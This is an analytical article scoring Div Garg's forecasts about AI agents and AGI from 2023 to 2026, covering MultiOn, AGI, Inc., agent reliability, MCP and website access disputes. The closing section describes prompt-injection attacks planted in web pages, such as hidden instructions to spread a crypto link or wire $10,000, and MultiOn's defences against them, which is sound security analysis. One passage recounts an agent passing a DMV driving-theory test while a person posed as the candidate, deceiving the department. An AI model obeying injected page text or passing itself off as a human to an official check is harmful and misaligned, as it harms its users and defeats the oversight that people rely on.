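# Div Garg's forecasts about AI agents and AGI

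## Who Div Garg is and how his forecasts can be tested

Div Garg is a computer scientist and entrepreneur in California who builds AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out the steps towards a goal a person gives it, for instance by clicking, typing or calling other software. In 2023 Garg co-founded MultiOn, an early maker of agents that operate websites, and in 2025 he founded AGI, Inc. Since 2023 he has publicly forecast what agents will do and when. His forecasts center on three ideas: that agents will become widespread, that they will become the main way people use computers, and that an agent that knows enough and acts reliably enough is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

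### MultiOn and AGI, Inc.

Before working on agents, Garg worked in robotics and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it try tasks and rewarding successful attempts. He worked on self-driving cars at Uber and on research prototypes at Google, and he told Cerebral Valley (2024), a newsletter about AI start-ups, that none of those prototypes became a real product. At Stanford he began a doctorate and created CS25, a course on transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrej Karpathy spoke to the class, and the recordings have more than a million views on YouTube. He left the doctorate to start MultiOn, but perhaps not permanently. He told Cerebral Valley that he had "dropped out", while his 2026 profile, Matchmaker.fm's *Div Garg*, still lists him as on leave.

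His co-founder, Omar Shaya, was a Stanford business student who took the course. Amazon (2024), whose Alexa Fund invested in MultiOn, dates the project to work that Shaya began in July 2022. Garg describes it as his own side project and says the first prototype came two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The first limited version, released in January 2023, was a browser extension, so it could reach any shop, mailbox or calendar where the user had already logged in. By November 2023 more than 30,000 people had joined a waiting list, and early in 2024 Garg said the test version had over 10,000 users. MultiOn also offered developers an API, an interface that lets one program send requests directly to another.

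In late November 2024 Garg was still giving interviews as MultiOn's chief executive. In December, MultiOn's *EOY Team and Business Updates* (2024) announced that he "has decided to depart the company to explore new things". Shaya signed the notice as chief executive and promised a turn to purely consumer products, with a new brand name within two months. In Cerebral Valley's *AGI, Inc*, an interview from early 2025, Garg said he had "spun out" the new company, but Shaya's notice mentions no spin-out. Garg also said in a 2026 podcast interview, Ascend's *Beyond Automation*, that MultiOn had ended up serving developers and businesses, not the consumer market Shaya had announced. The disagreement matters somewhat to the forecasts because the early ones were partly about MultiOn's own product, which Garg was no longer in a position to deliver after December 2024.

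*The AI Copilot Revolution with Div Garg of MULTI·ON*, a July 2023 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, introduced Garg as founder of "the AGI company Inc, also known as MultiOn" before the new company existed. Garg replied that he was not actively using the name but might later. AGI, Inc. now describes itself as an applied AI lab whose main work is an agent called AGI-0 and REAL Bench, a collection of imitation websites on which developers can test agents. It sells subscriptions and developer tools. By 2026 it was also training small models that run on a phone and operate it by tapping, scrolling and typing. When Ascend's host looked at the company's site, 162,000 people were waiting for the product.

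### What an agent does

Ordering groceries is a fair test of an agent, and Garg has often said he delegates it. In the July 2023 interview, he explained how MultiOn would handle a typed request such as ordering everything needed for a Thanksgiving dinner from Instacart, an American grocery delivery site.

The agent first read the page. A browser stores each page as a long tree of elements (the DOM, or document object model), most of which are useless for shopping. MultiOn's software reduced this tree to a short text that gave each button and field its own label, and Garg's team was starting to add information from screenshots. A language model, then OpenAI's GPT-4, received the text and the shopper's request and chose the next step, such as typing "cranberries" into the search box. It wrote the step as a command in a small language MultiOn designed for the purpose. Other software checked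 the command for signs of malice or a breach of privacy before turning it into clicks and keystrokes. The agent then read the page again after it changed.

Checking is the harder half of the loop. An agent can put the wrong cranberries in the cart and continue without detecting the error, or it can stray from the request altogether. Garg was trying out a second model, a critic, that compared each step with the shopper's original request. He also had the agent stop before clicking "buy", show the shopper what it had found and wait for approval.

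Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, tried almost exactly this errand with a test version of the agent in November 2024, and recounted it in the show's *The Evolution of AI Agents*. The agent shopped on Instacart until the site demanded an account, then paused. Labenz spent a few minutes getting it past this step by giving it his email address, fetching the confirmation code from his inbox and typing it in. The agent then carried on.

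Small error rates also add up over long tasks, which short demonstrations don't show. Suppose a dinner order takes forty steps, each step succeeds 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent. The whole order then succeeds about two times in three (0.99⁴⁰), so an agent can do well on single clicks and still often fail to order dinner. Reliability therefore means the share of attempts in which the agent completes the whole task correctly.

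MultiOn's agent was a computer-use agent, meaning that it worked through the buttons and text fields made for people. More narrowly, it was a web agent, because it did this in a browser. An agent could instead order through an API by sending the shop's server one structured message with product codes, quantities and a delivery time, but only if the shop offers such an interface and lets the agent in. In *The Advent of AGI*, a lecture to his old Stanford course in spring 2025, Garg granted that API agents are easier to build, easier to control and safer. He argued that computer-use agents can go wherever a person can, but that nobody can guarantee what they will do there.

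In the same lecture he ranked agents by how much human supervision they need, on a five-level scale like the one used for self-driving cars. At levels 1 and 2 the human is in control and the agent helps. His example of level 2 is Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant. At level 3 the agent directs most of the work while a human watches, corrects it and stands ready to take over, as in Windsurf, a more agentic code editor, and Cursor's Composer mode. At level 4 the agent works without a human in control, but there is some fallback. Garg's example is Waymo, whose cars drive themselves around San Francisco while human operators monitor them remotely. At level 5 no human is involved, even to monitor the agent.

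A grocery agent that fills the cart and waits for approval is at about level 3. The scale measures supervision, not competence, so an agent that orders the wrong groceries with nobody watching is still at level 5. Agents could therefore become more autonomous, as Garg forecasts, without getting the order right.

### The statements in order

These are the main forecasts, with the notion that each one concerns.

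- July 2023, The Cognitive Revolution: simple tasks ready for non-technical users in about three months, human-level ability possible in a couple of years (widespread agents).
- January 2024, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg*: everyday use in 2024, replacement of professional help in "maybe 2025 or even more" (widespread agents).
- Early 2024, Cerebral Valley: every piece of software becomes an agent, and in five years YouTube may not exist in its current form (agents as an interface).
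- 27 November 2024, The Cognitive Revolution: an "explosion of applications" in early 2025 (widespread agents).
- Early 2025, Cerebral Valley: AGI within about three years (AGI).
- Spring 2025, the Stanford lecture: agents will be more efficient than people at operating computers, and will eventually lead to something like AGI, with no date for either (agents as an interface, AGI).
- 2026, Ascend: maybe two years until there are agents that everyone trusts for everything, and no more need for apps in their present form (widespread agents, agents as an interface).

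Labenz recorded the November 2024 conversation on the day before Thanksgiving, and The Cognitive Revolution published it on 3 December. Cerebral Valley did not date its interview containing the AGI forecast. The interview includes a post that Garg wrote on 5 January 2025, and in the interview he calls OpenAI's computer-use agent Operator "more of a toy". OpenAI released Operator on 23 January, so the interview took place no earlier than that. It also took place before Garg's spring lecture, because it describes REAL Bench as a coming release and he told students at the lecture that the benchmark was live. His three-year AGI forecast therefore runs out in the first half of 2028.

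The Ascend interview dates from 2026, since Garg talks there about the AI browsers of "last year". Its two-year forecast is new and falls due in 2028. The condition is much stricter than in his earlier forecasts, which required only that agents be useful or that products reach the mainstream. When the host asked what excited him most about the next three to five years, he talked about machines taking over the writing of code, as they once took over weaving, and gave no new date for AGI. Metacast's *Div Garg, AGI Inc. Founder & CEO on Everyday AGI Agents* (2026) lists another podcast appearance under 20 March. The phrase "everyday AGI that books flights without errors" in its description concerns AGI as reliable action, but it reads as product advertising and includes no date.

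### Why the forecasts are hard to score

Garg made nearly all of these forecasts aloud while answering questions, and he hedges as people do when they talk. In November 2024 he said that many everyday tasks "might start working" in 2025, and it is not obvious what would count against that. The transcripts also contain errors. Anthropic's model Claude appears as "GLOD" in the transcript of the Stanford lecture, and MultiOn appears as "Meltown" in the one from Ascend. It would therefore be unwise to judge a forecast by a single "maybe".

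He also seldom gives a threshold. He predicted an "explosion of applications", for example, without saying how many would count or whether people had to use them. His most specific threshold is in his definition of AGI, which requires close to 99% accuracy. But he does not specify which tasks to test, and the arithmetic of the forty-step grocery order shows how much the result depends on their length.

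Some of Garg's statements are partly forecasts and partly business plans. When he said in July 2023 that "we should be good" in three months, he was talking about MultiOn's own product. A founder knows more about his product than outsiders do and can work to make such a forecast come true. He has no such advantage in predicting what billions of people will do with their phones, so a correct forecast about his own product is weak evidence for his forecasts about everyone else's behavior.

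Garg also sells agents. In the July 2023 interview he said he was raising MultiOn's first investment round, and founders tend not to predict slow progress while raising money. Labenz, who conducted three of the seven conversations on the list, disclosed late in the third that he was "a very small investor" in MultiOn, and added that he should probably have said so at the start. But in the same episode he also told listeners that the agent was not a viable substitute for a human assistant.

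Garg's optimism is not necessarily salesmanship, and his pessimism can also serve his business. In the Stanford lecture, he reported that OpenAI's computer-use model did poorly on a benchmark his own company had built. That company promises trustworthy agents, so it gains when the audience distrusts other companies' agents. Some of his admissions do go against his interest, though. In November 2024 he said that the technology had been too early that year, a comment that applied to his own product and his January forecast. I would mark down a forecast only if events contradicted it, whatever his motive for making it.

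Garg and his interviewers use "available", "useful" and "widespread" almost interchangeably, which causes much of the confusion. An agent is available when anybody can get it without an invitation. It is useful when people keep giving it real tasks because checking its work takes less effort than doing the job themselves. Agents are widespread when a large share of ordinary computer users, not only developers and enthusiasts, regularly use them this way. A long waiting list shows demand, but it doesn't show that an agent meets any of these definitions. Agents can also meet one definition well before they meet the others. By Garg's account to Cerebral Valley, any user could download MultiOn from the Chrome, Edge or Arc store early in 2024, but in November of that year he told Labenz that most people had still not used an agent.

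Each forecast can then receive one of five verdicts, as of December 2026:

- Held: what Garg described happened by the date he gave.
- Came later than forecast: it happened, but after that date.
- Did not hold: the date has passed and it still has not happened.
- Not yet due: the date lies ahead, whatever the trend suggests.
- Too vague to score: he gave no date, or no condition that an observer could check.

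Loose dates are given their ordinary meaning, so "a couple of years" from July 2023 means the summer of 2025. When one statement makes several claims, each is judged separately. This matters for the January 2024 interview because everyday use and the replacement of professional help are very different predictions, and Garg gave a firm year for only one of them.

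## When agents would become useful and widespread

### Three months for simple tasks

In July 2023, Labenz asked Garg on The Cognitive Revolution when people with no special interest in AI would use MultiOn simply because it was better than using a browser themselves. Garg predicted only that MultiOn would be able to give the agent to non-technical people to play around with, saying "in the next 3 months, I think we should be good". He thought it could already book a flight to Venice on a given date from a given airport. He said the remaining work was mostly engineering, because the same request made ten times could still lead to slightly different behavior each time.

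Garg said MultiOn was still far from being able to book a one-week trip to Italy. Complex requests like this could take twenty or more steps, and he didn't think GPT-4 could reason through that many. He expected that agents would need breakthroughs in the underlying models to handle them.

The three months ended in October 2023. In January 2024 MultiOn was still in a private test, and Garg said many people had not been able to try it. Anyone could download the agent early that year, so it reached non-technical people only a few months later than forecast. It is harder to tell whether they preferred it to their browsers, and his answer had not really addressed that.

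Labenz also asked whether agents would come to rival human employees, such as the executive assistants his friend's company supplies. Garg thought "human level full capabilities" were possible in the next couple of years, but still some way off. A forecast that something is possible is hard to disprove, but if this one is read as an estimate of when agents would reach that level, it was wrong, because they had not done so by the summer of 2025. That spring, Garg told Stanford students that the models were not ready for the real world, since even the best of them failed more than half the tasks on his company's benchmark.

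Garg was right that harder tasks would have to wait for better models, although he set no date for them. By April 2026, his new company's agent was good at tasks of up to about 50 steps but easily made mistakes at 1,000 or more, he told Shibu (2026) in *OpenAI Offered Me a Million Dollar Job. I Said No*.

### Everyday use in 2024

By January 2024 Garg had grown more skeptical about the models and more ambitious about his product. He told The Cognitive Revolution that GPT-4 was "really not that powerful". He said it could hold a good conversation, but its reasoning often proved wrong on inspection, like a paper full of impressive but incorrect mathematics. He still thought MultiOn was mature enough to win users. The plan was to do one daily task very well and solve the harder research problems along the way. He expected the agent to perform some chosen task with "a crazy amount of accuracy"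 by the end of that month, but he never named the task, so this forecast is too vague to score.

For 2024 as a whole, Garg wanted to be ready for people to "start using this in everyday life". He expected executive assistants to be among the first heavy users, since they already spent their days on the chores MultiOn was meant to take over. People who could not afford an assistant also stood to gain a lot, because they would go from no help to some. Garg expected agents to complement human assistants at first. Replacing professional help might take until "maybe 2025 or even more".

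Labenz had tried the product before the interview, using a prompt that Garg suggested. He asked the agent to read his recent tweets, search up to three sources for AI news he had not yet covered, and post a short tweet about it. The demonstration broadly worked and was impressive, though it was far from regular daily use. Labenz thought the tweet was below his usual standard, but none of the 5,000 people it reached questioned where it came from.

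Garg's forecast that agents would be in everyday use in 2024 did not come true, by his own account. In November 2024, Labenz asked him on The Cognitive Revolution what agents were doing for him day to day, and he answered, "Nothing that's been pervasive." He did use them for groceries, some other online shopping and much of his scheduling. He said the technology had been "too early" that year, and that MultiOn had offered agents to developers but "no one was able to build an application" with them.

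Labenz's own tests that week showed what "too early" meant. He asked the agent for tickets to two football games, the Detroit Lions on Thanksgiving and Michigan against Ohio State. It understood both requests and searched ticket sites successfully, but in a couple of cases it reported having a hard time finding tickets that were plainly on the screen.

Garg's forecast that agents would complement human assistants came true. His forecast about replacing them is too vague to score, because "or even more" sets no deadline.

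Garg's optimism in January 2024 rested partly on reinforcement learning, which he expected to bring large gains for agents but do little for language models in general. A year later he told Cerebral Valley that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, had shown that the method works with language models at scale, and the first use he mentioned was mathematical reasoning. He had backed the right method but underestimated how much it would do outside agents.

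### The year of agents

Garg expected early 2025 to bring an "explosion of applications" because he thought the technology that agents had lacked in 2024 was now arriving. He said in the November interview that nobody can build a cart before inventing the wheel. In October 2024, Anthropic had released computer use, which let developers have its model Claude look at screenshots, move a cursor and type. Garg called this a capability, not yet a product. He thought smaller companies would build narrow products with it, because the big labs had little interest in doing so.

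Labenz then asked him to describe life with agents a year later. Garg compared it to having Jarvis, the AI assistant in the *Iron Man* films. He said people would ask an agent to look through their files, book a flight or make a dentist appointment. He also expected mainstream products based on agents, and many applications that each specialized in one kind of task.

Companies did release such products in 2025. In January, OpenAI released Operator as a research preview for American subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers and handed control back to the user for logins and payments. In July, OpenAI built it into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and write reports and was available on cheaper plans too. Companies also released browsers with built-in agents, including Comet from the search company Perplexity in July and Atlas from OpenAI in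 October.

The forecast of mainstream products within a year came true in the sense that ordinary customers could get an agent from the maker of the best-known chatbot. The predicted "explosion of applications" is too vague to score, and most of these launches came after early 2025 anyway.

Judging whether people had assistants that helped with much of their day requires data on use, not just launches. Jeremy Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, examined hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet and its agent, using Perplexity's own data. Of the requests to the agent, 55% were personal and 30% were professional. The two largest categories of use were shopping for goods and help with courses. This is decent evidence for Garg's choice of examples, because people who had an agent did use it to shop. But the agent's users were disproportionately early adopters,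 people in richer and better-educated countries, and people in digital or knowledge-intensive work. The figures also describe what people asked the agent to do, not what it managed to do.

Early in 2025, Garg told Cerebral Valley that most people who had tried agents were disappointed, that few clear uses had emerged, and that Operator was "more of a toy". In the spring he called it "a work in progress". By November 2025, a year after the interview, the Jarvis he had described did not exist for most people, so that part of his forecast had not come true.

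### Why coding went first

Coding agents spread much faster, which Garg had not expected. In January 2024 he complained that GPT-4's code looked good but had so many bugs that dealing with them took all your time. Labenz disagreed, saying he used ChatGPT a lot for programming and found it a major speed-up, even with some debugging. Later events supported Labenz's view. By spring 2025 Garg was telling his Stanford audience that coding agents were the "most successful" so far, because they already wrote routine code and fixed bugs that had taken up engineers' time. Anthropic said its coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release.

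In November 2024, Garg distinguished actions that can be undone from actions that can't, which explains much of why an agent that can repair software would have trouble with a dentist appointment. A chatbot's bad answer does little harm, but a wrong purchase may be expensive and final, so the agent has to verify everything before it commits. He thought many users would accept a 20-minute wait if the job then got done reliably. He had changed his mind since July 2023, when he argued that consumer errands were a safe place to start because their errors were mostly reversible. A shopper could return an order, and someone whose agent sent the wrong message could apologize and blame the agent.

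Programmers can catch an agent's mistakes more easily than shoppers can. They can run the program, test a change and discard it before any customer sees it, and they were used to looking for mistakes long before agents existed. A traveler can check an agent's flight booking only by going through the details again, which is most of the work of booking a flight.

A man at Garg's Stanford lecture who was building agents himself described the difference. A coding agent had deleted 3,000 lines of his code the day before, and he had simply redone the work. His email agent had got stuck in a loop and sent an investor the same message five times. His wife, he said, would stop using an agent after a single mistake. Garg replied that models would improve and that developers should test an agent on perhaps a thousand scenarios from its own field. That is sensible advice for a company selling restaurant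 bookings, but it helps less with a general assistant, whose owner may ask for anything.

### Chores and managers

Garg bases his forecasts about work on the observation that people can do only one task at a time. In July 2023 he imagined one person launching perhaps 100 agents and hearing back as each finished. Executive assistants would stop clicking through a hundred services and become coordinators, telling the agent what to do next.

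In January 2024, Garg predicted that over the next couple of years, many "digital chores" that could be automated would be, and the jobs built around them would disappear as typists' jobs had. He expected new jobs in managing, teaching and programming agents, and pointed out that computers had ended up creating more work than they removed.

Garg's forecast that agents would handle these chores by about January 2026 did not hold. That month Peru (2026), in *AGI Is Showing What Hands-Free AI Can Actually Do on a Phone*, praised his new app for being unusual. She wrote that voice assistants could set a timer or report the weather, but that people usually had to go back to tapping through apps for anything more involved. Three months later, Garg still described countless small, boring digital tasks as the problem his company wanted to solve.

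The forecast about managers looks better, at least in software. Anthropic has said publicly that Claude writes most of the company's code, which leaves its engineers with more directing and reviewing to do. Because Anthropic makes a coding agent, it is one of the likeliest places to find people managing one. Still, this is very close to the working life Garg described in 2023, except that he described it for executive assistants and programmers adopted it first.

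Agents have done less well outside software. In a July review of the evidence, the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) listed complex real-world tasks among the things models still struggled with. The experiments he discussed included a real café and a real shop managed by AI, which had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin counted the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Garg's forecast that people would become managers of agents is too vague to score, because he never said how many people would or by when.

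### Was Garg unusually early?

Other people who followed agents closely gave dates similar to Garg's. Labenz had been saying since GPT-4's launch in March 2023 that agents needed about six months, which pointed to October, Garg's deadline for simple tasks. In January 2024 Labenz admitted that his forecast had been wrong. He said this was partly because the version of GPT-4 that could read images had arrived later than he expected.

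The forecast for 2025 was the industry's standard view. Labenz introduced it in November 2024 by saying that Garg agreed with recent suggestions from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his January 2025 essay *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. All these people were building agents or, in Labenz's case, had a small investment in one, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the forecast than it looks.

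Andrej Karpathy, a founding member and former employee of OpenAI, was much more cautious. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the "decade" of agents, not the year. He said agents still could not use computers well enough or keep learning from what people told them, and he thought fixing such problems would take about ten years. The rapid spread of coding agents suggests that his timeline was too long for programming, but for the errands Garg liked to talk about, it has so far been more accurate than Garg's.

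### The consumer assistant in 2026

The assistant Garg described in 2023 now exists as a phone app, though few people have it. AGI Inc. lists a TechCrunch report on its Android app dated 6 January 2026. Garg told Shibu that by the end of April, active users were testing the app and the waiting list had grown to about 500,000. The user speaks and the agent operates the phone's apps, for instance to call an Uber, order coffee or answer email. Garg said people valued it most when their hands were busy, such as when driving. He put the company's revenue at $1 million or more and expected around $20 million for the year.

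He also acknowledged that "today's agents often fail". Some customers had tried the product on risky jobs such as online transactions and complicated software systems, and one complained that it had messed up an Amazon cloud account. The company responded with guidelines on what the agent was ready for and what was still to come. In March, Garg had said in *AGI Inc. Demonstrates Prototype Mobile-Use Agent Platform at MWC* that the company's "first major goal" was to use apps as well as a friend or an executive assistant could. In 2023 he had thought that human-level ability might be only a couple of years away.

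Larger companies are not obviously ahead of Garg on phone agents. AndroidGuys' *TECNO Expands EllaClaw AI Agent With Cross-App Intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the phone maker Tecno had an agent that works across apps, but only in a closed test. In August, Ahmed's *Google’s Android chief lays out his vision* (2026) still described agents that handle phone tasks without constant prompting as something Google and others predict for the future. Samsung appears to be developing an agent called Galaxy Claw, according to Sharma and AssembleDebug's *Samsung's 'Galaxy Claw' is no longer a mystery* (2026). It could act across email, calendar, messages and calls, and run tasks on a schedule, but Samsung had not confirmed a launch date as of mid-November. In October, Bonggolto's *Anthropic’s Claude Duet wants to do your job while you’re offline* (2026) reported on Anthropic's agent for work,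 Claude Duet, which keeps working while its user is offline.

Garg's examples have hardly changed in three years. He hoped agents would be making dentist appointments in 2025, and in April 2026 a dentist appointment was still on his list of things to ask the phone for. His example of a week-long trip has moved from Italy to Paris. When Shibu asked what came next, Garg described an assistant that would notice the upcoming trip, plan all seven days and book everything.

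## Agents as the next way of using computers

Garg expects assistants like this to change how everyone uses a computer. He told his Stanford students in 2025 that his "key thesis" was that agents will be more efficient than humans at using computers. People would then say what they want and leave the clicking and typing to a large number of digital assistants.

Garg tends to treat two claims as one: that agents can operate software well, and that people will prefer to use computers through them. An agent could fill in forms faster than its owner, who might still prefer to use the software himself. In early 2024 Garg said in Cerebral Valley's *CV Deep Dive* that he no longer touched his keyboard and mouse because he could control everything through a single text box, though he presumably still typed in it. He expected Slack, Gmail and Amazon each to have an agent, and a personal agent to deal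 with them all on its owner's behalf. By 2026 he had moved from text to voice. He told Ascend that people won't need apps in their present form, since those were made for clicking and typing, and that an interface that adapts to each user will replace them.

The second claim is harder to believe in full, because people often find out what they want by looking at the options. In Garg's November 2024 example, a user asks for a weekend flight to Paris, and the agent still has to learn whether the traveler wants an evening departure, a nonstop flight or a particular airline. MultiOn had the agent fill in some of these details and offer choices for the rest. Ten flights are much easier to compare on a screen than by ear, so this design keeps a visual interface even if the traveler never visits the airline's website. Garg also told The Cognitive Revolution that users would sometimes want to take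 over and do things manually.

Garg forecast that YouTube may not exist in its current form by early 2029. This is the least natural application of his thesis about agents, since watching videos isn't a chore that people want to get done.

### Two meanings of "Software 3.0"

In the Stanford lecture, Garg referred students to his blog post "Software 3.0", which he said touched on some of these ideas. The phrase is now much better known from Karpathy, who used it with a different meaning in a June 2025 talk, after Garg's lecture.

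Karpathy was describing how people make software. In his scheme, Software 1.0 is code that programmers write, Software 2.0 is a neural network that learns from data, and Software 3.0 is a language model that people program by writing instructions in English. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* concludes that everyone becomes a programmer, because everyone speaks a natural language. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach describes a later version in which agents do more of the implementation while people set the design and check the result.

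Garg's thesis is about who operates software after it is written. A person could write a program in plain English and then operate it by hand, which would fit Karpathy's definition of Software 3.0 but not Garg's thesis. The success of coding agents is therefore good evidence for Software 3.0 but only indirect evidence for Garg's thesis.

### The case for using screens

Garg has mostly bet on agents that use screens, even though he considers API agents safer and easier to build and control.

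Garg's starting point is that the web is built for people using keyboards and mice. An agent that can use the same pages needs no change to existing software and can, in principle, work on the whole internet. It can also log in and make payments as its owner would, without requesting or buying API access from a company.

The web's human design helps an agent only to the extent that the agent perceives pages as people do, and often it doesn't. MultiOn's agent read a page's code as well as its appearance. Garg explained in November 2024 that it could therefore take in ten screens' worth of a page without scrolling, or click on an element that was invisible to a person. It could also miss something obvious because the site had embedded it in an unusual way. Garg's team had to constrain the agent to make it behave more like a human.

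Garg told the students that APIs are no substitute because only about 5% of them are public. He gave no source, and the figure looks low. In the early 2020s, developer surveys by Postman, a company that makes tools for working with APIs, put the public share at roughly 10% to 20%. But the public share is a poor measure of what an agent can do, because some APIs are far more useful than others. Gmail and Google Calendar have public APIs, and those two are more useful to a personal assistant than thousands of obscure ones. Private APIs may also be good enough for agents to use. A restaurant-delivery service, for example, may have an excellent API that it reserves for its own app. Labenz pointed out in November 2024 that when a shopper drags a slider on a travel site, the page usually sends a request to an internal API anyway. The owner could let agents send that request directly, so their access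 depends on whether owners want to allow it, which can't be inferred from a count of today's public APIs.

Garg also argues that clicking and typing form a very small set of actions, so an agent that masters them can generalize to any interface. He said in November 2024 that websites are less diverse than they look because most are made of the same menus, text fields and navigation bars, and that training on one shopping site had improved MultiOn's agent on others. He thought an agent trained on enough websites would be able to handle the rest.

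This is partly right, but an agent needs to know much more than how to click to choose the right action. Garg gave the best counterexample himself when he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents* that he still didn't know how to operate Amazon's cloud service well after probably more than 1,000 visits. At Stanford, he thought training could get an agent to 99.9% on any one website, but he accepted that doing so on each of millions was a hard challenge.

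### The special lane

Garg's last premise is about time, and in November 2024 he explained it by comparing web agents to self-driving cars. Engineers could have made driving easy for computers by adding a special lane full of sensors to every highway, so that cars only had to follow it. The engineering would have been simple, but building the lanes might have taken ten years of construction and politics, so self-driving start-ups taught their cars to use ordinary roads.

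Garg thought infrastructure that lets agents call a site's functions directly could well be the future, and he had considered proposing an open standard for it. But he called it a "multiyear" project even if somebody started immediately. A company that opened its API to agents would have to work out who was calling it and whether the call was safe. It would also give up a website it had carefully optimized for the way people shop, and he expected its product and engineering teams to resist. Until that infrastructure existed, he thought agents should use websites the way people do.

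Anthropic had started two days earlier, on 25 November 2024, when it released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to other software. The owner of a service runs a small program, called an MCP server, that lists the actions an agent may take, such as searching messages or creating a calendar event, and the information each action requires. Any agent that supports MCP can read the list and request an action. Connecting 10 agents to 100 services could require 1,000 separate connections without a common format, but with MCP it takes 110 implementations, one for each agent and service.

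Few people in Garg's Stanford audience had used MCP when he asked them in spring 2025. But OpenAI had adopted it in March, and Google and Microsoft soon followed. By December 2025, when Anthropic handed MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers, and its developer kits were being downloaded 97 million times a month. Companies had agreed on a format in about a year, much faster than Garg's analogy suggested.

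The analogy failed here because a highway lane is useless until it is long, whereas a software company can build its own small part of the software equivalent in an afternoon and benefit immediately. MCP also weakened one of Garg's arguments against APIs, which was that they keep changing and each one needs a different agent. As he explained in the lecture, MCP hides those differences behind a standard wrapper.

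A wrapper doesn't give a company a reason to let strangers' agents in, though, and getting companies to do so has taken years. In May 2026, a year and a half after MCP's release, Axios' *Software needs to evolve to make way for the agents* (2026) reported that the industry was only starting to build software meant for agents. Garg's "multiyear" estimate has therefore held for the web as a whole, but it was too long for the format.

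Axios made almost the same comparison as Garg, likening agents to self-driving cars on roads built for humans. It was more hopeful than Garg about a special lane for agents, because new routes for software are much easier to build than new roads. Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, told Axios that agents will find efficient ways to communicate with each other without imitating button clicks.

Agents in 2026 probably already do most of their serious work without using the screen. Coding agents read and edit files and run text commands. When Anthropic let its desktop agent control a user's screen in March 2026, it had the agent try direct connections to services first and use the mouse only where there was none. Microsoft's *AI at Work: When Software's Biggest Users Are Not Human* describes agents as becoming the primary operators of business software. It recommends building interfaces for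 both humans and agents, writing company procedures as skills an agent can follow, and preparing data for agents to use. Microsoft sells such software, so this is partly a sales pitch, but its customers do control the systems they want agents to use.

Mozilla's *The Interface Is No Longer the Product* describes agents that use existing apps as a bridge, and apps built for agents as the more important change. Garg said something similar in 2024, when he described screens as the right way to start but allowed that the paradigm might change later. He was right that agents would need the screen for a long time, but it has become the fallback sooner than he expected, at least at work.

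### Will websites let agents in?

Owners of consumer websites, by contrast, may lose money when an agent does the shopping. In January 2024 Garg saw mostly goodwill. Businesses were asking to use MultiOn for marketing and outreach, and few outside the San Francisco Bay Area had thought much about agents. He hoped sites would come to trust MultiOn's agent and let it in, while perhaps refusing others. By November he thought there might be a backlash at first, but that sites would cooperate in the long run because agents would bring them customers and revenue.

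Labenz suggested that the answer would depend on the business. Instacart might welcome any agent that bought groceries, while a ticket seller that had fought bots for years might try to ban all agents.

Some of Garg's demonstrations show why a site might side with the ticket sellers. He told the Stanford class about an agent that passed California's online driving-theory test while the motor vehicle department recorded the screen and watched the supposed candidate on camera. A person held their hands over the keyboard while the agent answered all the questions. Garg's team told the department afterwards, and he said it sent them a license anyway. The agent worked because the site couldn't distinguish it from a person, which Garg presents as an advantage of human-like agents.

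In November 2025 Amazon took this problem to court by suing Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, and continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity argued that a customer's agent should have the same rights as the customer, and accused Amazon of bullying a competitor to protect its advertising. Amazon supported other agents. Its Alexa Fund had invested in MultiOn, and its own "Buy for Me" agent bought goods for customers from other companies' websites.

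In March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction after finding strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put her order on hold within days, and neither order settled the underlying case. Garg had told students that a screen agent doesn't need to ask a service provider for access because it can use the interface as its owner does. If Chesney's distinction between the customer's permission and the provider's survives, screen agents will lose much of their appeal.

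eBay also changed its user agreement, effective February 2026, to prohibit shopping agents that act without its permission. This is consistent with Garg's forecast, since he expected some early resistance. His claim that websites will cooperate in the long run is too vague to score because he never said how long that would take.

Some cooperation already exists, mainly on payments. Shops normally assume that whoever enters the card details wants the goods. When an agent pays, the shop needs to know that the agent is genuine and that its owner approved the purchase. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets an agent send a shop a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same month, includes a signed record of what the shopper authorized. In October,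 Visa introduced a way for shops to tell approved agents from other bots. Garg told Ascend in 2026 that his company was working with Visa on agent payments, including virtual cards that an agent could use without seeing the owner's real one.

Many large companies have endorsed these standards, but shoppers have been less enthusiastic. OpenAI used its protocol for Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods without leaving ChatGPT. In March 2026 the company said the first version had not been flexible enough, and that it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. Walmart said that shoppers completed purchases inside ChatGPT at about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to its website. Shoppers were evidently happy to let an AI find a product but preferred to buy it from the shop themselves. This is some evidence against Garg's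 thesis, because checkout is one of the dullest parts of shopping and should be among the easiest to hand over to an agent.

### Hidden instructions

Agents that use websites are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a page or message so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text and cannot always tell them apart.

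Garg was worried about prompt injection by July 2023, when few people had agents. He told The Cognitive Revolution that someone could hide a link to a crypto wallet on a website, along with instructions for the agent to spread the link. In January 2024 he said MultiOn had built classifiers to catch injections, although it had not yet seen a real one. Soon afterwards he gave Cerebral Valley the example of a page with a hidden instruction to wire $10,000 to a stranger. MultiOn had hired a security expert to attack its agent. The expert had found some weaknesses, and the company was building safeguards against them.

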